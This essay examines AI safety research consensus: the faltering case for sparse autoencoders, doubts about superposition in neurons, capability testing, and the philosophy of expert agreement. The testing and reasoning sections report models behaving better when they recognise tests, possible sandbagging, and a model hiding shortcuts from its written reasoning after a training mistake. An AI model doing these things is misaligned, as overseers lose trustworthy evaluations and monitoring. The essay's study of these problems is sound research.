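In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team, tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting users who intend harm. They predicted that a classifier limited to a few SAE features would learn the essential concepts and ignore incidental patterns in the training data. They therefore expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, a simple classifier that can use all the activations. They trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some of which included new attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

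The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts. The best SAE classifiers matched it on familiar prompts and did somewhat worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could spot such flaws about as well. "We really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, but the advantages they saw disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a good simple baseline.

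Smith and colleagues changed course because of other teams' results as well as their own. Those teams had also failed to find an advantage for SAEs in classification, in steering a model's behaviour and in making a model forget dangerous knowledge. If a breakthrough tool would beat simple methods on half of such tests and a niche tool on a tenth, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should be 64 per cent sure that the tool is niche after one failure and 91 per cent sure after four. The second figure is too high if the failures share a cause, such as one faulty way of training SAEs. Smith's team set aside basic research on SAEs for the time being and speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in them.

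Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied that this was a poor test because even a flawless SAE might not produce a classifier that works better on unfamiliar data. Marks thought that when a method that involves no interpretability wins, the result should lower hopes for interpretability in general, not only for SAEs. Smith and colleagues partly conceded the first point, saying that after seeing the results they were "a lot more confused" about whether an ideal SAE should have won.

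Marks thought interpretability was mostly valuable for correcting a known fault in a model's reasoning when no available data isolates the fault. Marks's example was a classifier that had learned to rely on gender, but a cruder method that deletes gendered words later did well on the same task. Marks accepted that this weakened the practical evidence but still thought the argument was sound. The two sides agreed about the results but not about what the experiment had tested, which they could have settled before anyone ran it.

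Researchers were still divided over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an artificial test with known true features, of which SAEs recovered 9 per cent. A July review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), still ranks SAEs among the most promising ways to address the difficulty of reading networks. It warns that they may split one concept across several features or merge several concepts into one, and that the largest models may need tens or hundreds of millions of features. According to a Stanford web page, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), another paper replies to an earlier study called AxBench, and its title says that SAEs can beat simple methods at steering.

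The large company teams have moved on from the original ambition. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted substantially over the past year, from trying to break models down completely into interpretable parts to work that could help safety within 18 months. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the team's newer tools, which is also an autoencoder but passes activations through ordinary sentences instead of a stock of features. Kantamneni, one of the paper's lead authors, also led the 2025 study that found little use for SAEs.

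In Laudan's terms, the field had agreed to pursue SAEs but had not yet accepted that they worked. Pursuing them was defensible given the early results, but people made an avoidable mistake in how they measured progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) look back on the DeepMind team's 2024 work and find "significant tactical errors". The team had improved its SAEs on the usual measures of how well they copy a model's activations, but had learned little about whether SAEs could make models understandable. It learned far more once it tried them on tasks that people cared about for other reasons.

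Not everyone accepts that lesson. One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that nobody could have predicted how Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory would change the world, and that demanding results within ten years steers people away from deep discoveries. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal on similar grounds, as a large bet that may well fail. Both objections are reasonable arguments for funding some long bets, but they are weaker reasons to go a year without running a test that takes as little work as a linear probe.

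### Do neurons have single meanings?

Researchers developed SAEs to solve a problem they thought they had found in neurons. A neuron produces one number in response to what the network is processing. Early studies of image models found neurons that responded to unrelated things, the most famous of which reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. If this is right, neurons can't be interpreted one at a time.

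This view has been close to standard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) treats neurons as unsuitable natural units. The review has more than two dozen authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, although it warns that it need not reflect each author's view. In July 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still called explanations of single neurons "fragile and often misleading".

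The main challenge came from Nick Cammarata, who found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, together with Chris Olah, in 2019. In that circuit, an image model seemed to spread its concept of a car across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) called this a misreading. No later part of the network reads the car back out of the dog neurons, so nothing was hidden there. It was the only such circuit they published, and Cammarata knows of no other.

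Cammarata also estimates that in one open language model roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting high and low responses separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The figures depend heavily on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds to Donald Trump also responds weakly to people around him. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

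Other researchers had been moving the same way. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a language model's computations involve about as few neurons as SAE features. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron responses in part of one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They also wrote short descriptions of what neurons do. Given only a neuron's description, a second AI model could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

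*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, gives the most helpful explanation of how so many people could have gone wrong. Earlier researchers mostly studied what makes a neuron respond, while Shone and Dunlap studied what it then contributes to the model's output. One neuron responds to text about a password-cracking tool and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

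Neurons do respond to unrelated inputs, but it is now in doubt whether this makes them unreadable. The papers that drew this conclusion are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because both the 2023 SAE paper and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of research problems, trace the difficulty to early work by Olah, Elhage and their colleagues. The 2024 survey said only that superposition may be the cause, mentioned that researchers might be looking for the wrong concepts, and asked for more work on the question.

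Two months is too soon to replace one consensus with another. The November figure of 2.9 per cent came from a single model, and inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but many more neurons. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Anyone who wants to follow the model's reasoning has to read all of these neurons, however clear each one is. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position and expects superposition in the channel that carries information between a model's layers, but not in the neurons.

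Results from practical tests are also mixed. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs also did worse than such classifiers, so these comparisons are worth checking before moving a research budget from features to neurons.

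### Testing models for dangerous abilities

In a survey by O'Brien and colleagues that closed in March 2025, 53 experts placed tests for deception, hacking ability and help with weapons among their top five areas. Developers and regulators expected such tests to show, before release, whether a model could do serious harm.

The agreement succeeded in one respect, because almost every leading developer now runs such tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes tests of capability as "almost ubiquitous", though very uneven in rigour. It also reports that several developers can no longer use their tests to rule out a high level of risk from hacking or biological weapons. The models may have become more dangerous, or the tests may now be too easy, since a perfect score doesn't show how much further a model's abilities go.

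The Singapore contributors add that models' awareness of being tested "erodes trust in the validity of some assessments". Nanda and colleagues give an example from 2025. The rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When interpretability researchers partly suppressed its internal signal that it was in a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. It may be higher without any awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found the same kind of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, in cases where the model had written nothing about it.

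These examples concern how a model behaves, while the survey's top areas mostly concerned what a model can do. The Singapore contributors worry about both, because a model that recognises when it is being tested might also underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

The experts of early 2025 had foreseen the difficulty, since they ranked the detection of hidden abilities sixth. They scored areas for importance and tractability, so a regulator cannot use those scores to judge how far to trust existing tests. An area can rank high because its current methods are weak. The 2026 contributors still rank evaluation as a priority and now ask for tests that work even when a model can tell it is being tested.

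In the Sonnet 4.5 case, an interpretability tool exposed the problem at a time when SAEs, the field's flagship method, were losing favour. The tool used a simpler technique than an SAE. A workshop that had ranked testing above interpretability, or the reverse, would have missed that testing needed interpretability.

### Readable reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, so people or other AI systems can check it for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, about 40 researchers including staff of the leading AI companies, called this readability a new opportunity for safety. They warned that it was fragile because changes in how developers train models could destroy it. A year later the Singapore contributors listed honest and readable reasoning among their priorities.

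In October 2026 Google described an accident that bears directly on the warning. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to its written reasoning during a training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone reading only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

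A model's written reasoning can also become less readable without any such accident. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey gives this as one reason for Anthropic to invest in tools that inspect a model's activations directly.

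Seventeen months after the paper, its warning looks right. The signatories knew how companies train models, and they named the kind of change that would cause harm, so Google's accident could count as evidence. But "fragile" sets no date or amount, so almost any decline would confirm it, and if reasoning had stayed readable, the signatories could still have called it fragile. A forecast of the share of unmentioned shortcuts in 2026 would have been easier to prove wrong.

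The agreement also had limited power to prevent the problem researchers had warned about, because developers can break a shared rule by mistake. Google presents the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Did the agreement fail, or did the evidence move?

Researchers should change their minds when new evidence arrives. To tell whether their original agreement was a failure of judgement, one can ask whether the contrary evidence was available at the time and how hard they had looked for it.

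Most of the evidence about awareness of tests arrived later, because it took more capable models to show the problem clearly. The evidence about neurons was partly new. Cammarata attributes some of the change to improvements in network design that were meant to help models learn and happened to make their neurons easier to interpret. The last layer of the image model that the early researchers studied had almost no readable neurons, but when Cammarata retrained the model with these improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were readable. The evidence about the car circuit, by contrast, could have been checked from the start, but one of the circuit's discoverers took about seven years to publicly withdraw the mistaken reading.

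The SAE case is the clearest example of evidence that people could have had sooner. Linear probes existed in 2023, and Bushnaq's complaint about the quality of the copies was public in 2024. But the people who had invested most in SAEs ran the tests themselves and published the results even though they had hoped for better ones, which is the opposite of what groupthink in Janis's sense would predict. Their agreement seems to have affected what they measured more than what they were willing to admit.

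### "Entirely foreseeable"

Another commenter on the DeepMind post called the disappointment with the most ambitious kind of interpretability "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship". Some years earlier, this commenter had left interpretability out of a list of open problems in machine learning safety. Because the list has a date, it is better evidence of early doubt than the commenter's memory would be.

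Memory is unreliable evidence here. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those told that a certain outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who were not told, even when asked to answer as if they did not know. Readers of the DeepMind post also know the outcome, so they may overestimate how predictable it was.

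Even a doubt recorded before an approach failed is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. If ten popular approaches each have one public critic and half of the approaches disappoint, five critics will look far-sighted, even if none of them could tell a good approach from a bad one. To credit a critic with foresight, we would have to check how many of the approaches that person doubted went on to work. Supporters need the same check, since they can always say afterwards that the evidence changed.

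### What a proper count would need

Four cases are too few to estimate how often approaches the field agreed on have failed. Even if two of the four counted as failures and the four were a random sample of everything the field has agreed on, the true failure rate could lie anywhere between about 7 and 93 per cent. The cases are neither random nor independent, because researchers built SAEs to solve the problem they believed neurons posed. The selection rule also depends on people announcing that they have changed their minds. The commenter who had called the outcome foreseeable also thanked Nanda for making such an announcement, and observed that "most people pivot quietly".

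A better count would start from a list made before the results were known. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) would be a good basis because its entries explain how each agenda is supposed to reduce risk and name some of the people involved. For every agenda on the list, researchers could ask its supporters and critics what they expect it to achieve by 2028 and write down the answers now. In 2028, judges who had not seen those forecasts could record what each agenda had achieved. The count would then give approaches that people had quietly abandoned the same weight as SAEs.

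## When is agreement evidence that a view is true?

Until somebody makes such a count, a funder who hears that a workshop agreed on a view has to judge how strongly the agreement supports it. Mathematicians have worked on this question since the eighteenth century, and philosophers of science have proposed several accounts of which agreements to trust.

We can test all of these ideas on a single claim. Suppose that in early 2024 thirty interpretability researchers voted on whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would beat simpler methods on practical safety tasks, and 24 said yes. The vote and the probabilities in the calculations below are invented, but many researchers did hope that the claim was true, and test results published in 2025 mostly contradicted it.

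### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than a single member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives the modern version. A group votes between two answers, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above 50 per cent. The voters are independent, so whether one is right has no bearing on whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

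If each voter is right 65 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 72 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 31 is right 96 per cent of the time. The larger group does better because its correct members are more likely to outvote those who are wrong.

When voters are worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 43 per cent of the time, and in a group of 31 only 29 per cent, so asking one person would be more reliable. Experts could fall below chance on questions where they share a misleading habit, such as favouring complicated mathematics.

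Under the same assumptions, we can calculate how far the vote on SAEs should change our minds. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time says yes to a true claim with probability 0.65 and to a false one with probability 0.35. A yes is therefore 0.65/0.35, or about 1.857, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each yes multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio, and each no divides them by it. After 24 yeses and six noes, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.857 to the power of 18, so someone who started with even odds would now put them at about 69,000 to 1.

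A vote by 24 researchers doesn't justify that much confidence in any view. Part of the problem may be that the 65 per cent accuracy figure is too high. Two independent judges that accurate would agree on 54.5 per cent of two-way choices, and the judges of safety proposals in TASTE agreed slightly less often. But most of the overconfidence comes from treating the voters as independent.

### Why secret ballots do not make people independent

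Writing judgements down privately stops participants from copying one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that participants' votes can still be correlated, because the same causes act on all of them. The participants may have read the same evidence, learnt the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot, noisy room. If a widely read paper misled one of them, it probably misled the others too.

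A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* judges each make an error with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The variance of the judges' average error is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. For independent judges the variance would be 1 divided by their number. The group is therefore as good as this many independent judges:

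*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Thirty judges with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 30/9.7, or about three, independent judges. Inviting more people with the same correlation hardly helps. A hundred participants, roughly the number who met in Singapore, would be equivalent to 3.3 independent judges, and the limit for a group of any size is 1/0.3, also about 3.3. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make the original 30 equivalent to nearly eight. An organiser with money for more travel grants should therefore spend it on people who learnt about the subject in a different way from the existing participants.

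Three independent judges who all said yes would move even odds to about 6 to 1, far below 69,000 to 1. Even 6 to 1 is too high, since a fifth of the participants said no.

Participants who have all read the same papers can be misled together. Suppose the papers point the right way three times in four, and each participant has an 80 per cent chance of being right when the papers are sound and a 20 per cent chance when they mislead. Overall, each participant is still right 65 per cent of the time, and the correlation between any two is 0.3. We should expect about 24 of the 30 to be right when the papers are sound, and about 24 to be wrong when the papers mislead.

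A vote of 24 to 6 is therefore equally likely whether or not the papers were sound, so the odds that the majority is right are the odds that the papers were sound, 3 to 1. If 300 people had voted and split 240 to 60, the odds would still be 3 to 1. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove more generally that even an enormous group is only as reliable as the facts available to it.

Nobody has measured the correlation between AI safety researchers' errors, and it presumably varies by question. It was probably high for SAEs, because researchers relied on the same few measures and learnt them from the same small set of papers.

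### Choosing people who already agree

Some people in effective altruism worry that agreement within their own community reflects only who joined and stayed. If so, a vote among members could come out the same way whether or not the claim was true, even if every member were honest, independent and well informed.

How much evidence a vote provides depends on how strongly the invitations favoured one side. Suppose that 65 per cent of all researchers in the field would support the claim about SAEs if it were true and 35 per cent if it were false. The table shows how confident someone who started with even odds should be in the claim after a vote of 24 to 6.

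| How likely supporters were to attend, compared with sceptics | Odds after 24 of 30 vote yes |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 69,000 to 1 that the claim is true |
| Twice as likely | About 170 to 1 that it is true |
| Four times as likely | About 5 to 4 that it is true |
| Ten times as likely | About 49 to 1 that it is false |

The last row is correct on these assumptions, though it looks strange. If supporters were ten times as likely to attend and the claim were true, 95 per cent of the participants should have supported it, but only 80 per cent did. If the organisers had invited only supporters, all 30 participants would have voted yes whether or not the claim was true, and the odds would have stayed even.

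These figures treat participants as otherwise independent, so the large ones are still far too high. They also assume that we know how participants were invited, which organisers of AI safety meetings rarely publish. Without knowing whether supporters were twice or ten times as likely to attend, a reader cannot tell whether the vote is evidence for or against the claim.

An organiser could reply that the people who know most about SAEs chose to work on them, and few people choose to work on a method they think is useless. A random sample of computer scientists would include more sceptics, but also more people who had never trained an SAE. This is a real difficulty, but some people know SAEs well without having been selected for believing in them. The best guests might be researchers who tried SAEs and went back to something simpler, or people who worked for years on a rival method.

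### Would unanimity be better?

Finnur Dellsén, a philosopher, argues that unanimity is often weaker evidence for a theory than a consensus with some dissent, so 30 votes out of 30 may be weaker evidence than 24. His paper *Consensus versus Unanimity* gives the example of an outsider who cannot assess a theory and knows only how many experts accept it. The outsider thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of groupthink, which here means that once a majority had formed, nearly everyone else adopted its view without looking at the evidence. If there was no groupthink, each remaining expert has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the theory if it is true.

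Under these assumptions, agreement is most convincing when 95 of 100 experts agree. Complete agreement is only about as convincing as agreement among 86, because independent experts who are each right 90 per cent of the time would seldom all agree, whereas people copying a majority easily would. Dellsén does not apply this to matters such as the shape of the Earth, where experts have hardly any chance of being wrong.

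The six dissenters in the SAE vote are evidence against blind copying. They are not evidence that the papers everyone relied on were sound, because a group misled by those papers would also have had about six dissenters.

### Is knowledge the best explanation?

Probabilities like these are hard to estimate for a real meeting. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller suggests asking why the group agrees. The members may want to present a united front, they may be right by luck, or something may systematically mislead them. Miller argues that we can infer that they probably know what they are talking about only when knowledge explains the agreement better than any of these.

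Miller proposes three conditions, which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Members mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same standards of evidence.
2. Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the view, and nobody is ignoring evidence that seems to contradict it.
3. The members are socially diverse, for example in who funds them.

Miller illustrates a failure of the first condition with the statement from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to one study, delegates could accept it because terms such as "family planning" were open to interpretation. To explain the third condition, Miller imagines that many kinds of study find passive smoking harmless, and that a reader then learns tobacco companies paid for all of them. The studies would still agree, but their funding would now explain the agreement better than the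 truth of their finding would.

People can also agree on a mistake for unrelated reasons, without any conspiracy or shared prejudice. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but bacteria caused most of them. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, the accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term acid treatments than they would have from short courses of antibiotics.

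The hypothetical vote on SAEs does badly on the first two conditions. "Practical safety tasks" could mean detecting harmful users or repairing a known fault in a model, and Sam Marks and the DeepMind team disagreed about this kind of question after the 2025 tests. The supporting evidence came mostly from one family of measurements, and Lucius Bushnaq had publicly complained that the rebuilt activations were poor copies. The group might have seemed to meet the third condition because its members came from several companies and universities, but most of them would have invested time and reputation in the same method.

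On Miller's account, there was therefore reason for caution in 2024, even without estimating a correlation. But such faults are easy to find in a view after learning that it failed. A fairer test would be to apply the three conditions to approaches whose results nobody yet knows, and see whether those that pass do better.

### Medical consensus conferences

Medicine has far more experience than AI safety with formal meetings meant to produce agreement. Starting in the 1970s, the US National Institutes of Health held more than 150 conferences at which a panel heard the evidence on a disputed treatment and issued a statement.

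Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science, doubts that expert consensus meetings discover much. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, argues from history that science often progresses without consensus. Her later criticism of the NIH, as Miller explains in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, is that it usually held its consensus meetings too early or too late. A consensus statement is premature when the evidence is too thin to settle a question and redundant when the evidence is clear. A meeting can help only when there is enough evidence but people have not yet put it together.

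The vote on SAEs would have been premature, because in early 2024 researchers had rarely compared SAEs with simple classifiers on practical tasks. Thirty researchers would have learnt more by spending the two days on that comparison. By mid-2025 several teams had published such comparisons, which anyone could read without a meeting.

Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel object in *Explicating different ways of consensus making* that Solomon generalised from two of the NIH's conferences. They also ask why, if such meetings only announce what researchers already think, an NIH conference in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 gave different advice on breast cancer screening. Solomon has suggested that countries differ in their resources and values. If so, a conference can do something that publishing studies does not, because its panel must decide what to recommend as well as what is true. Kosolosky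 and Van Bouwel therefore distinguish agreement among experts from agreement between experts and the wider society. The NIH programme has since ended, and *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public* proposes reviewing its conferences to see what effect the public forum had on the advice.

Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, proposes that a meeting should include all the available evidence, assess each piece in several respects (such as quality and relevance), and narrow the range of opinion. Stegenga observes that narrowing opinion is worthless without the other two, since a meeting could do it by adopting the view of its oldest member.

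Stegenga describes two panels that handled the evidence well and still could not agree. In 2006 the Public Health Agency of Canada asked specialists whether influenza spreads mainly by touch or through the air. They had not settled the question after two days, and neither had similar meetings elsewhere. In the 1950s a panel of American geneticists produced estimates of the danger of radiation that differed by a factor of more than a thousand, but in their published report they claimed no disagreement about "fundamental conclusions". According to the historian John Beatty, whose work Miller also describes, the geneticists feared that physicists would take over radiation safety if they admitted their disagreement, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

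The imaginary SAE workshop has the opposite fault. It narrowed opinion to 24 against 6 but considered mainly one kind of evidence and assessed that evidence in only a few respects. A reader can apply Stegenga's criteria to a published report without knowing who was right, by checking which evidence the panel discussed and which it left out.

### Agreeing to let a view stand

Other philosophers question whether experts should seek agreement at all. Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, write that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that a minority too serious to dismiss improves that discussion. They think demanding near-unanimity is harmful because it gives scientists a reason to hide their differences, as the geneticists did.

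One proposal is a weaker kind of agreement, in which members accept a view as the group's position because they think the discussion was good enough. A member of an appointments committee may prefer another candidate and still accept the committee's choice because it considered both fairly. The group would report who disagreed and why.

Under this proposal, the SAE workshop would report that 24 of the 30 participants expected SAEs to win, and that the other six did not but thought the majority had properly considered their objections. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel doubt that minorities will often be willing to say this. If the six refused, readers would still learn that the majority had not dealt with an objection. In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) similarly argues that scientists who have not reached a consensus should not report only the majority's view.

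None of this makes the majority more likely to be right, but a funder who read that six researchers thought the reconstructed activations were inaccurate could have paid someone to check.

### Why a field may do better if it does not agree too soon

Agreement changes what people work on next, so it affects what evidence will exist in a few years. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with computer models of scientists who choose between theories, test their choices and share the results.

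In a simplified example, an established method works in half of all trials and a new method works in 60 per cent, but nobody knows this yet. Ten teams each try the new method once and drop it if it succeeds in fewer than half the trials they can see. If all ten pool their results, they have a 17 per cent chance of seeing four successes or fewer. If that happens, the whole field abandons the better method and never tries it again, so nobody discovers the mistake.

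Now suppose the teams work in five pairs that don't share results with each other. Each pair drops the new method only if both of its trials fail, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that all five pairs drop it is about 1 in 10,000, so at least one pair almost always continues and can later correct the others.

Isolation wastes effort when the new method is worse than the old one, because separate pairs take longer to find out. If the new method works only 40 per cent of the time, a field that pools its results drops it in 63 per cent of cases, but each separate pair drops it in only 36 per cent. Miller's review reports a similar trade-off between speed and reliability in one of Zollman's models. In later models by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, some researchers had biases that no evidence could change, and the community sometimes settled on a falsehood or never agreed. So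 the disagreement has to be the kind that evidence can eventually resolve.

A workshop that endorsed SAEs in 2024 would have reinforced a choice the field had already made. If a few well-funded groups had kept studying single neurons, someone might have noticed sooner that the usual reason for preferring SAEs was open to doubt. Agreement may also discourage people from reopening a question. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer describe this effect in political debate in *The consensus paradox*.

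### Acting before the conditions are met

Governments and funders can object that no consensus will ever satisfy all these philosophers. An official deciding this month whether a company may release a model cannot wait for several independent lines of evidence, a diverse panel and satisfied dissenters. Some people also gain from delay. Miller's review mentions Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's argument that politically motivated outsiders manufactured doubt about climate change by keeping the controversy alive. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann warn that demanding a united scientific front before acting sets a standard science often cannot meet.

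The objection is right that decisions need less certainty than knowledge does. Suppose a project on SAEs costs 1 unit and returns 1.6 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. At even odds, the expected return is 0.8, so the project isn't worth funding. If the vote is weak evidence that moves the odds only to 3 to 1 in favor, the expected return rises to 1.2, so it is worth funding.

But the size of the odds still affects what the funder does about the other approaches. A funder who believed the odds were 69,000 to 1 would have no reason to keep paying for work on neurons or simple classifiers. At 3 to 1, the funder would expect to be wrong one time in four, and would keep some of that work going.

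Doctors in the 1970s had ulcer patients in pain and could reasonably treat them according to the accepted theory. But they did not also have to neglect the alternative theory that bacteria caused ulcers. It had so few supporters by 1984 that Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to get a hearing for it, then cured himself with antibiotics.
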